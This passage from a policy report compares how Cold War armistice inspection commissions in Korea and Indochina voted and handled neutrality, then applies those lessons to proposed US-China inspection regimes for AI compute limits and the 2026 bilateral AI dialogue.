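The evidence better supports the opposite view, that governments tolerated the commissions partly because they were useful channels. The United States wanted Canada to stay on the Vietnam commission, and Hanoi kept receiving commissioners after it ended inspection in the North. In 1966 and 1967, several governments also tried to use the commission to start peace negotiations. Delworth's epilogue, published by Canada Declassified, describes such proposals from outside Canada.

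South Vietnam fits this explanation less well. Nhu cultivated Maneli, but a year later the Canadians were hiding Seaborn's mission from the generals who had replaced Diem's government. A private channel between Washington and Hanoi threatened Saigon because Washington might reach a settlement without it.

The commission was also not the only channel to Hanoi. The Government of Canada's *Vietnam War, 1963-1968* has a separate chapter on the 1966 visits by Chester Ronning, a retired Canadian diplomat who did not sit on the commission. But commissioners could travel between Saigon and Hanoi without attracting much attention. This required a seat on the commission, a reason to hold meetings and a place on the aircraft, but no inspection teams. A government that valued the channel could therefore keep the delegations while preventing them from inspecting anything.

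## How voting rules and neutral members shaped the findings

Suppose one side accuses the other of landing forbidden aircraft at an inland airfield. The members friendly to the accuser think the evidence proves the accusation, and the members friendly to the accused disagree. The outcome then depends on the voting rule.

If members voted with their blocs on a complaint, the NNSC would split two to two and make no finding. The NNRC dealt only with prisoners, but under its rule the same four votes would cancel out and India would decide. India would also decide under the ICSC's ordinary majority rule, because Canada and Poland would vote on opposite sides. The ICSC needed all three votes for the violations most likely to restart the war, and the ICCS needed all four for any finding, so the complaint would fail under those rules.

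When a complaint fails, the accused side keeps its aircraft on the airfield and can point out that the commission has not found against it. A rule that produces no finding when the blocs disagree therefore favours whichever side breaks the agreement more often.

### Counting the combinations

One way to compare the rules is to count the combinations of yes and no votes that produce a finding. Four members can vote in sixteen ways. If three yes votes are enough, five of the sixteen produce a finding, one in which all four members vote yes and four with a single dissenter.

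| Rule | Votes needed | Combinations that produce a finding | Chance of a finding if each member recognises a real violation four times in five | Result if the blocs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSC, if three votes were enough | 3 of 4 | 5 of 16 (31%) | 82% | No finding |
| NNRC | 3 of 5 | 16 of 32 (50%) | 94% | India decides |
| ICSC, most questions | 2 of 3 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 90% | India decides |
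| ICSC, gravest violations | 3 of 3 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 51% | No finding |
| ICCS | 4 of 4 | 1 of 16 (6%) | 41% | No finding |

The NNSC's place in the table is uncertain because the armistice did not say how many votes carried a motion. Lloyd said in Hansard that a two-to-two vote prevented any action, but that would be true whether the commission needed three votes or all four. In 1957 Sweden and Switzerland maintained that the commission could act only if its members agreed, which suggests unanimity. If they were describing the normal rule, the NNSC belongs beside the ICCS, with one passing combination of votes in sixteen.

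The percentages in the third column assume that each member votes independently and is as likely to vote yes as no. Inspectors with good evidence would agree more often, so the fourth column keeps the votes independent but gives each member an 80 per cent chance of recognising a real violation. Under these assumptions even the four-member commissions do fairly well, and the NNSC would have confirmed about four in five real violations if three votes were enough.

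### What bloc voting does to the count

The members did not judge independently. The Czechoslovaks and Poles in Korea settled their positions with the Northern side beforehand, and the Swiss usually sided with the Swedes. Four of the five combinations of votes that could pass a motion in the NNSC required one member to vote against its partner, for example Poland joining Sweden and Switzerland against Czechoslovakia.

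If each pair always votes together, the sixteen combinations shrink to four, and only the one with both pairs in favour produces a finding. That 25 per cent is slightly lower than the NNSC's 31 per cent but higher than the ICCS's 6 per cent, because the ICCS's four possible vetoes become two. Voting in pairs therefore does not by itself make a balanced commission unworkable.

The greater problem is that each complaint accuses one of the sides. If the accused side's friends always vote no, the chance of a finding falls to zero in the NNSC and the ICCS, however good the evidence. In the NNRC and under the ICSC's majority rule, the chance falls only to 80 per cent, because India still recognises four real violations in five. This is why the balanced commissions did much worse in practice than the count of combinations suggests.

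Bloc voting also makes the neutral member more powerful. If the members voted independently, India would decide the result in the ICSC half the time, when Canada and Poland disagreed, and in the NNRC in six of the sixteen ways the other four members could vote. When members vote in blocs and the blocs disagree, India decides every case.

India's influence on the ICSC went beyond its vote. Schreiber, in *The Road to Hell*, a paper written at the Canadian Forces College, points out that India held the permanent chair and that the secretariat under the chair produced the reports on investigations. In 1955 India had more than 1,000 people on the Vietnam commission, while Canada had 150. Canada could pass a proposal over Polish opposition only in a form India would accept, so the published finding might be much milder than Canada wanted.

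### What people meant by neutral

The Korean armistice defined neutral nations as those whose combat forces had not fought in Korea, so Poland and Sweden both qualified. This test was easy to apply, but it concerned only a government's past conduct and was no guide to how its inspectors would treat evidence.

Many people expected a neutral member to keep an equal distance from the two sides. In Vietnam this often meant looking for a compromise between Canada and Poland. But either side can move the midpoint by asking for more.

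Ramesh Thakur, a political scientist who studied the ICSC, thought an early dispute over its inspectors' freedom of movement set the pattern for the future. By October 1954 North Vietnam was restricting the inspection teams. According to Schreiber, it demanded 48 hours' notice of an inspection, and when the ICSC agreed, it also required a North Vietnamese guide to accompany each team in addition to the liaison officer. A team could not go without the guide. Schreiber quotes Thakur as saying that the teams' zone of action shrank from the whole of Vietnam on 10 September to a strip ten kilometres wide by 21 December. In Thakur's account of the debate, Poland agreed with North Vietnam, Canada tried to make the commission more forceful, and India retreated from a broad view to a compromise.

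India's retreat had some legal basis. The ceasefire agreement gave mobile teams free movement only along the frontiers, the coast and the demarcation line, so the September zone was wider than the text guaranteed. But the agreement did not make a missing guide grounds for cancelling an inspection. An inspector who judged each dispute by the text might have accepted the limit on territory but rejected the requirement for a guide.

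Under this third idea of neutrality, a member judges each case on its merits but may still prefer one side. John Holmes, who helped to direct Canadian policy on Indochina, called it "a judicial approach". He meant a willingness to look at the evidence and, if necessary, agree to decisions that the South Vietnamese, the French or the Americans would dislike. He also thought the conference had appointed Canada to make sure that the Western side got a fair hearing.

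In August 1954, Lester Pearson, then foreign minister, instructed the first Canadian commissioner, Sherwood Lett, to "reflect a Western outlook" while keeping "an attitude of judicial impartiality". It was hard to do both. The Canadian government's aims included a regional defence organisation against communism and strong non-communist governments outside communist-held areas. President Eisenhower was less concerned with impartiality and said that membership would put Canada "in a position where it can block things".

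India's representatives did not always claim to be impartial between the two camps. At the 1961 Laos conference, Krishna Menon said that Canada, Poland and India represented the different "points of view, and ideologies, or alignments" in the world, according to *Peacekeeping and foreign policy*, Thakur's article on the commission. On this view, India was a third party with its own policy. That is more realistic than treating India as a judge, but it means the deciding vote could change whenever Indian policy did.

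### Thakur's count of decisions

Thakur examined how closely the delegations' votes followed their countries' foreign policies. He counted decisions in the ICSC's eleven interim reports on Vietnam and its three special reports, which together cover 1954 to February 1965. He defined a decision as any ruling or finding on a complaint or investigation, including a disputed vote on whether to proceed. He paid less attention to Poland because he did not know its foreign policy well and had few Polish sources.

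He divided the years at points that mattered both in Vietnam and in India's foreign relations. The first period ended in 1956, the year set for the elections. The second ran to 1959, when Hanoi began actively directing the southern insurgency. The third, from 1959 to 1962, included the start of large-scale American intervention and the violent phase of India's conflict with China. The last ended with the American bombing of the North and the withdrawal of the inspection teams stationed there.

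His way of weighting decisions, as he acknowledged in a note, could make a government that admitted inspectors look worse than one that kept them out. If the commission reported thirty instances of something together, he counted thirty. If a government refused to let the commission investigate thirty complaints, there was usually only one decision to count against it. A government that allowed thirty investigations and lost every case could therefore look thirty times worse than one that refused them all.

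Figures on reprisals in the South also depend on the unit counted. Marxists Internet Archive's *We Open the File*, which puts Hanoi's case, reports 42 cases in which the commission found that the South had taken reprisals against former resistance members. Those cases involved 2,749 people whom the authorities had arrested, wounded or killed. Jasica, the Polish lawyer, put the number of southern breaches by January 1959 at 49. Counting people instead of cases changes the figure far more than switching between these sources, and neither 42 nor 49 includes complaints that the South prevented the commission from investigating.

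Thakur also warned that the published reports might not reflect what the delegations had said in private. If a Polish member got the wording of a report critical of the North softened and then signed it, a tally would show a vote against an ally. If a team never left its base, there might be no vote to count.

An even more basic problem with the last period is that Thakur had few reports to count. The final interim report stopped in February 1961, and only the two special reports of February 1965 followed the Special Report of June 1962. The count also misses India's most revealing choice in those years, its refusal to release the 1963 legal report on northern subversion, because that refusal left no published report to count.

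### India's changing interests

Both blocs found fault with India. In 1966 Canada's foreign ministry wrote that its "sense of dissatisfaction and frustration with Indian policy" was not as intense in any other international forum (quoted by Brendan Kelly in Lansdowne and colleagues). Canadian diplomats believed that India often sought compromise for its own sake when the facts called for a firmer line against the North. China's Zhou Enlai was also critical, and spoke of the Indians "with anger, contempt, and disdain" when he met Maneli, the Polish delegation head, in Beijing in 1963.

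Complaints from both sides do not prove that India was fair. China and India had gone to war the previous year, so Zhou's anger may have had little to do with India's votes in Vietnam. Canada was angry about the votes, but it wanted a stronger record against the North.

Kelly suggests that India had older reasons for caution besides its wish to please Moscow after the war of 1962. India was hostile to Western colonialism and disliked the French and then the American presence in South-East Asia. It also seems to have expected the Viet Minh to reunify Vietnam eventually, so provoking them would have been unwise.

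These interests fit India's behaviour after 1962 fairly well. In February 1965 India joined Poland in reporting the American air strikes without the background that Canada wanted, although the war with China might have been expected to bring India closer to the United States. India's ties to the Soviet Union help to explain this.

India's vote against the North in June 1962 is harder to attribute to its relations with China. The vote came during the violent phase of their border conflict, when India had reason to resent China's allies. But the North had also been sending men and weapons south since 1959, and complaints were accumulating. A neutral that cared only about evidence would also have become more critical of Hanoi in those years. Thakur's third period includes both changes, so we cannot tell from the votes in it which one influenced India.

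Writers have used India's quarrel with China to explain both its hardness towards Hanoi before the war and its softness afterwards. Both explanations may be right, since India's interest in Moscow grew after the war. But because the same quarrel can explain votes in either direction, these explanations need support from Indian records of why the government chose as it did.

### Why a tally cannot measure bias

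If the South committed thirty of the forty violations alleged against it and the North committed ten of forty, a member that judged every complaint correctly would uphold three times as many against the South and look biased. A member that upheld twenty against each side would look balanced, but it would have wrongly cleared the South at least ten times and wrongly condemned the North at least ten times.

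An honest member could also produce the thirty-to-ten result if each side had committed thirty violations but the inspectors could prove all of the South's and only ten of the North's. This is close to what happened with arms, which were much easier to detect in the South. A member who insisted on proof would have found against the South more often, and an opponent could reasonably have complained that this rewarded concealment.

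To tell these possibilities apart, a historian needs to know which complaints were true, or at least what evidence the members saw. Comparing similar cases from the two zones would help. If a member accepted a kind of document as proof against one side but rejected it against the other, that would suggest bias whatever the totals were.

A member's arguments can also reveal bias. As the American military presence grew in the late 1950s, Canada argued that the ceasefire limited the number of foreign troops without specifying their nationality. About 150,000 French troops had left, so on this reading up to 150,000 Americans could replace them. Schreiber calls the argument "ingenious, if not completely ethical". The agreement did allow the rotation of troops, but replacing one country's army with another's is a very loose reading of "rotation". Canada would very probably have rejected the same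 argument for a Chinese army in the North.

A commission member's vote against a friendly government is usually more informative than a vote for one. Kelly writes that Canadian diplomats had trouble recalling any Polish vote against North Vietnam, whereas Canada did censure the South. Most prominently, Canada supported the 1962 finding on the American build-up. This is good evidence that Canada would sometimes follow the facts, though by then the build-up was hard to deny.

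The recollections about Poland need some caution because they come from its opponents. Less than two weeks after the commission began work, Pearson warned Lett in his instructions to expect "obstruction, deceit, and bad faith" from the Poles. Yet a Canadian delegate found the first Polish commissioner cooperative and friendly. The stronger evidence against Poland is its own delegation's report to Warsaw about delaying the inquiry at Pakha to give the northern army time. This report establishes a motive, which votes alone cannot do.

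The voting rules that governments preferred also suggest what they expected. *Canada's Role in the International Commission for Supervision and Control in Laos* (Dai 1973) reports that Canada opposed the unanimity rule that the communist states demanded in 1962. Canada was willing to risk being outvoted by India and Poland for the chance to outvote Poland with India. The communist states preferred a rule under which neither Canada nor Poland could be outvoted. This suggests that they expected majority findings to hurt them more, but they may have feared an unfair Indian vote, a fair one, or both.

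### Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia

Sweden and Switzerland faced criticism from both sides in Korea. The Czechoslovaks and Poles regarded them as friends of the UN Command, which had nominated them, while South Korea never accepted the commission as neutral.

Serving in Korea also gave Switzerland a way to show that its neutrality was useful. According to Zala and colleagues, the United States and the Soviet Union had both taken a very negative view of Swiss conduct in the Second World War. After 1949 the United States pressed Switzerland to join Western sanctions against the Eastern bloc. In practice the Swiss had joined the Western order completely, but they stayed out of the United Nations because its charter did not allow the special neutral status they wanted. Their service in Korea partly made up for that absence.

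This gave the Swiss mixed incentives, because they sympathised with the West but their reputation depended on appearing independent of it. They stayed on the NNSC when the Americans wanted it dissolved, which is evidence that they were not simply loyal to the UN Command. Their decision also illustrates how a neutral may act to protect its reputation when the merits of a case favour a different decision.

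A count of votes would show Sweden and Switzerland agreeing almost as regularly as Czechoslovakia and Poland, although only the Czechoslovaks and Poles are known to have taken instructions from an army under inspection. The Swedes and Swiss could have agreed because they read the evidence alike, because they shared Western sympathies, or because the other pair's discipline left a lone dissenter with no influence. Their refusal to certify the age of the fighters at Uiju without seeing the flight log is better evidence of impartiality, since the position was sound whichever side owned the airfield.

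In 1954 Eden suggested Indonesia as one of five Asian states that might supervise the Vietnamese ceasefire as neutrals. By the 1973 settlement, General Suharto's army-led government had suppressed the country's Communist Party, and Indonesia joined the ICCS as Canada's anti-communist partner. It still met the Korean definition of a neutral because it had not fought in Vietnam.

Whether Indonesia judged complaints fairly made little difference to the ICCS's findings. Findings had to be unanimous, so Indonesia could block one that the other three members supported, but it could not get one adopted if Poland or Hungary objected.

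## Who would inspect under current AI proposals, 2024–2026

Governments have not created an international inspectorate for artificial intelligence (AI), but researchers have proposed several. Like the negotiators in Korea and Indochina, these researchers have to decide who inspects, what the inspectors may see and who can block a finding.

### What inspectors might check

Developers train a large AI model by running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips, usually thousands in one data centre. An agreement could restrict the chips a country holds, the data centres that house them, the size of each training run, or certain kinds of research.

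Chips and data centres are the easiest to check because they are physical objects, and large data centres also use a lot of electricity. Training runs are harder to check because the same chips can also run existing models for users. Research may leave little physical trace, so inspectors would have to compare what a laboratory declares with what its staff tell them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose delaying, possibly for decades, AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations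 in total, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows, and the American model gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many, according to figures that Scher and colleagues take from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development.

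Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and developers need thousands of them for the most advanced models. But a developer with fewer chips can perform the same number of operations by running them for longer. A thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would pass the lower limit in under three hours and reach the upper limit in about twelve days. A hundred would reach the upper limit in about four months. An inspector who counted the chips once a year would know the site's capacity but would need continuous records to know how many operations it had performed.

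### A council of two

The draft makes the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. A technical body coordinates the restrictions and their verification. The two countries would try to bring as many others as possible into the coalition, and the council could later admit states with significant power or particular influence over AI development. These criteria favour influential states, whereas the Korean and Indochinese negotiators chose members mainly for their relations with the two sides.

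Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve a change. However, when two members vote on an accusation against one of them, they can only agree or tie, so the accused could block a finding unless the rules barred it from voting or gave someone else the deciding vote.

The draft supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, which makes joint findings less important. Scher and colleagues reason that governments with little trust in each other must each be able to check compliance to their own satisfaction. Intelligence agencies would work with domestic law enforcement to find existing chips, using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. They could also use challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a place it suspects. Authorities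 would track new chips from the factories, which is feasible because there are few of them. They would check on research partly through interviews.

American officials could then conclude, without a Chinese official's signature, that China was cheating, and Chinese officials could do the same about the United States. Either government would still have to convince others if it wanted help with enforcement. Evidence that satisfies an intelligence agency may not be enough to convince them, as Dulles acknowledged about North Korean rearmament in 1957. The draft's penalties include sanctions and visa bans, and the draft allows the coalition to disrupt a dangerous project, so other governments would have good reason to ask for proof.

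Relying on domestic law enforcement is also difficult because the figures would be declarations by the inspected side. If Chinese police count the chips in Chinese data centres and American police count those in American ones, each government would need some way to test the other's count.

Scher and colleagues do not claim that governments are ready to sign. They accept that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and that verification could expose sensitive information.

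### Equipment both sides could trust

The draft also calls for monitoring what the chips are doing, beginning with whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues cite earlier work on such methods, including a 2025 study by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin School.

Any recording device in a data centre has to satisfy both the host government and its rival. The host may fear that the device will copy a valuable model or reveal military work, while the rival may fear that the host has tampered with it. Neither is likely to accept a device that the other designed and built alone. They might instead agree on a simple design that both can examine, and let each side pick finished devices at random to take apart. A device that reported only whether a run had stayed below the limit would also reveal less than a full record of the calculations.

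If both governments trusted the readings, they would have fewer facts to argue about in the council. But the equipment would be useless for undeclared chips, and the governments would still need to agree on who could enter a suspected site.

### Who inspected under earlier treaties

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues looked for guidance in past arms-control agreements. They worked with a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University during an online research event in April 2026, sorting 99 verification arrangements from 31 agreements by who did the inspecting.

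| Type of agreement | Arrangements | Parties inspect each other | An international body inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 61 | 58 (95%) | 3 (5%) |
| Multilateral | 38 | 20 (53%) | 18 (47%) |

In the multilateral agreements, 26 per cent of the arrangements used a body that the treaty had created and 21 per cent used an existing outside body, which works out at ten and eight arrangements.

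The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles is a well-known example of party-on-party inspection. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched the trucks leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe this arrangement in a separate analysis of the same database, which they say covers 33 treaties.

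Chennery and colleagues also found that international bodies were responsible for nine of the 13 challenge verifications, although they accounted for only 21 of the 99 arrangements. They take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when inspection is adversarial. They recommend "bilateral government-to-lab oversight" in the near term, while governments prepare for an international AI inspectorate.

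The figures support the recommendation only weakly. They show what governments agreed to, not how often inspectors caught a violation. Each agreement contributes about three arrangements on average, so a few detailed American–Soviet treaties could account for many of the 58 bilateral cases. The challenge figure also seems to come from the terms of the agreements. If so, it is not evidence that anyone found the inspectors credible. "Government-to-lab" oversight also differs from the arrangements in the database, in which governments inspected other governments' facilities. If the phrase means that each government inspects its own companies, the 95 per cent figure is no precedent for it.

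The Korean and Indochinese commissions are mostly or entirely missing from the data, which cover arrangements from 1959 to 2015 and so exclude the Korean armistice of 1953 and the Geneva agreements of 1954. The Laos protocol of 1962 and the Paris agreement of 1973 fall within the period, but neither analysis lists the agreements it used. Both agreements settled wars, so an arms-control database probably leaves them out. They would also fit its categories badly, because several countries signed them but the main dispute was between two camps, and the inspectors belonged to an international body. At most three of the 61 bilateral arrangements involved such a body.

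### A new international inspectorate

Andersson Sundén and colleagues use much the same data but recommend a new international organisation, modelled partly on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They ask what inspection a worldwide AI treaty would need and set aside whether the United States and China would accept such an organisation.

The proposed inspectorate would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with data that companies volunteered. It would visit the most important sites routinely, and others after an anomaly or at a member state's request. In the database, international bodies used remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of inspectors sent by one treaty party to another, partly because international bodies could invest in permanent cameras, seals and sensors.

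An unusual pattern of computing would automatically set off a challenge inspection, without any state having to accuse anyone. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this is necessary because states have tended not to request formal challenge inspections when the violator had a powerful ally.

An automatic trigger could start an inspection even when governments were reluctant to make an accusation. But governments would first have to agree on what counted as an anomaly, and a company would often have an innocent explanation for one. Someone would then have to judge the explanation and decide whether the host could delay the visit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list setting the triggers and working out the access rules among the tasks that remain. Much of the data would come from the countries and companies under inspection, so a government hiding a data centre might also hide the centre's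 electricity use.

They recognise other weaknesses in the comparison with arms control. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a model's abilities were dangerous. AI abilities also change every six to 24 months, so the inspection rules would need constant revision. Recruitment would be difficult too, because international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

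Andersson Sundén and colleagues' data contain one precedent for the American institute's reliance on national intelligence, which is that states have promised in treaties not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of surveillance. All ten clauses of this kind came from bilateral treaties, as did all seven bans on concealment. The researchers want a worldwide AI treaty to protect such surveillance too, which they say would be new.

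The two recommendations differ largely because they assume different numbers of parties. Two governments can send inspectors to each other's sites, but a treaty with more than a hundred members could hardly have every pair of members inspect each other. The American institute's draft falls between them, since it aims for worldwide participation but leaves control with two powers.

### Talks between the United States and China

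The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks, but their announced plans do not include inspection. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the two countries' first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry described the meeting at a press conference, which the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻 covered in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

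Later that month Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Both governments announced that the dialogue would continue and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. The American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and gives the timing of the next exchange as "by November", while the Chinese one refers to AI and says "in November". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it.

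The incident channel would carry warnings about events such as an autonomous AI system breaking into a foreign computer network. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

The channel would therefore depend on what each government chose to report about its own companies. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government could assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. An inspector with access to the company's records might help answer that, but a message through the channel would provide only the accused government's word.

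The Chinese agenda for November went slightly further. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely subjects after speaking to people involved in the talks. The list, reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, consisted of a common scale of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in AI discussions. The account wanted the reporting rules to set deadlines and consequences for failing to report. These rules would give each government a stronger duty to report, but no way to discover what the other had left out.

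Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Exchanging methods would not require either country to let the other test its models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters dispatch published by AsiaOne (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve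 humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the meeting contained the leaders' understanding that humans would control military AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or defined what counts as a major military action. Inspectors would struggle to verify such a promise even under a detailed treaty. A computer record might show that an officer approved an attack, but it could not easily show whether he had considered the decision or simply accepted the system's recommendation.

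*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, dated the next US-China AI dialogue to the 27th, evidently of November. Three days before that, Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. No report has come to light of the meeting taking place or of its results.

The wider relationship between the United States and China gives little reason to expect inspection soon. On 16 November the United States further restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to the Straits Times. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami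 in mid-December, with tariff cuts and a trade truce still to settle.

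## Whether balanced membership would suit a US–China AI inspectorate

Proposals for AI inspection mostly cite nuclear, chemical and missile treaties as precedents, so the comparisons below with Korea and Indochina are this report's own inferences.

### The case for balance

Balanced membership has one large political advantage, because neither the United States nor China is likely to open its data centres to inspectors it had no share in choosing. Scher and colleagues seem to assume this in their draft agreement, which requires both countries to approve the inspectors when one demands access to a suspected site in the other. The technical body that coordinates verification would keep lists of acceptable inspectors ready.

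The history of arms control only partly supports this argument. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's inspectors live beside a factory, though neither helped choose the inspectors it hosted. Reciprocity can therefore persuade a government to admit its rival's inspectors. Balanced membership is more useful when governments also want outsiders to believe the findings.

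A friendly inspector also protects the host against mistaken accusations. Chips serving ordinary users can look from outside as if they are training a new model, and an inspector who knows the host's industry could explain this before an accusation became official. This protection would matter more than it did in Korea because the penalties could be much heavier. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow countries to sabotage a dangerous AI project or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by military force.

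Even a divided team could give governments useful information. If an inspector nominated by China agreed that a Chinese company had broken the limits, few people would doubt the finding, just as Canada's vote in 1962 made the finding against South Vietnam more credible. A predictable split would be less informative, but the separate reports might still agree on how many chips were in a building or when the host let inspectors in.

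These are good reasons to include members friendly to each side on an inspection team, but they don't justify letting either side block inspections or suppress the team's findings.

### Starting an inspection

The draft shares the main weakness of the Korean armistice. The Executive Council must approve a challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The armistice at least required the NNSC to investigate. An accused government could also delay an inspection by rejecting the proposed inspectors.

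Delay would be more harmful than it was in Korea. The fighters at Uiju were still on the airfield when the inspectors arrived, but a developer can finish a training run, move the model elsewhere and erase the records before inspectors arrive. Under the draft, a government has five days to answer a request for clarification, and a host has 24 hours to open a site once the council calls for an inspection. In those six days, about 2,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, could reach the draft's upper limit of 10^24 operations if they ran at full speed, as could about 4,000 at half speed.

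At declared sites, deadlock would stop the activity under inspection, whereas in Korea it protected the accused. For any training run between the draft's lower and upper limits, inspectors from both countries must be present and approve the run in writing before it starts, so it cannot begin if they disagree. Either country could therefore block the other's legitimate projects for commercial reasons. Even so, deadlock over AI would be easier to handle at declared sites than it was in Korea, though more dangerous at hidden ones.

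### Unequal openness

The NNSC learned much more about the South than the North, and an AI inspectorate would probably learn more about the United States than China. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that a government can use without the suspected country's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Satellites can observe both countries, but the other methods work better where journalists can publish leaks and companies disclose their spending.

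American export controls partly make up for this. According to VOA, the United States licenses some sales of advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, so American officials should have records of those sales. They would know less about chips made in China, and Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture as a way to avoid customs checks. The American advantage would shrink as China made more of its own chips.

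The draft improves on the Korean armistice by requiring an inventory. Each country would have to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s within 120 days, and update the register at least every 90 days. Entries would include the cluster's location and, where available, the chips' serial numbers. An inspector who found an unlisted cluster would not have to work out when it had arrived, a question nobody could settle at Uiju.

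The inventory would help only if inspectors could look for chips missing from it. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. If both hid the same number, inspectors would probably find more in the more open country, and equal membership would not correct that imbalance.

### Candidate neutral states

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest doing sensitive checks in a country not strongly aligned with either side, but they don't propose a particular country. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have named states it would accept, so the evidence on the candidates below is indirect and comes from their alliances, disputes and earlier service.

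| State | In its favour | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Outside NATO; has served on the NNSC since 1953 | Close to the West; adopted EU sanctions against Russia in 2022 |
| Sweden | The same experience in Korea | Joined NATO in 2024 |
| India | Chaired the Indochina commissions; belongs with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies | Fought Chinese troops on the border in 2020; belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia |
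| Indonesia | Served on the ICCS; has no military alliance with either power; joined BRICS in 2025 | Has a small AI industry from which to recruit inspectors |
| Singapore | Technical expertise; close economic ties with both powers | Lets American warships and aircraft use its bases |
| United Arab Emirates | Money and energy for large data centres; ties with both powers | Its AI industry depends on American chips |

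Singapore probably has the best mix of expertise and relations with both sides, and Switzerland has the most relevant experience, but the US or China could plausibly reject either one. China would find India difficult to accept. Suitable neutral states are scarcer than in 1953, when a state only had to have stayed out of the fighting in Korea.

Chip supply makes neutrality even harder to maintain. A neutral country that wants its own AI industry needs chips that American companies mostly design and Taiwan mostly makes, so the United States could pressure it. Taiwan could not be neutral because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest including Taiwan through a separate arrangement, like the one that lets international inspectors visit its nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

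The problem is smaller if the neutral country only hosts equipment. Harack and colleagues argue that hosting a data centre for verification would give a country little diplomatic or military power, and that using several countries would keep any one of them from threatening to shut the system down. A casting vote would give a country much more influence, as it gave India, so the United States and China would probably find it easier to agree on a host than on a country to hold that vote.

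The United States and China could also recruit international civil servants instead of relying on a neutral state. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. But its neutrality would depend on who controlled it. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the two countries jointly appoint the head of the technical body, and either can veto the body's decisions.

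### Members that change sides

Poland and Hungary held seats as communist states, and the Czech Republic inherited Czechoslovakia's, but all three now belong to NATO. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last for decades if necessary, so alliances could change as much during its lifetime. If each power nominated friendly states, it would need a right to replace them, which the Korean armistice did not provide. The rules should also let work continue while a seat is empty, since the ICCS stopped work for three months between Canada's departure and Iran's arrival.

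If the United States and China were the only members, no ally could change sides. A neutral member with a casting vote would still be a problem, because if it moved towards one power, that power would have little reason to agree to replace it.

A host that changed sides could do more damage than a member that did. North Korea gained no valuable technology when it expelled the Czech and Polish officers, but a country that seized a verification data centre might obtain secret AI models. Harack and colleagues suggest that each power might keep the right to erase or destroy all the computers' memory without the other's consent. This would protect their secrets but also let either power end the checks within minutes.

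### Limits overtaken by technology

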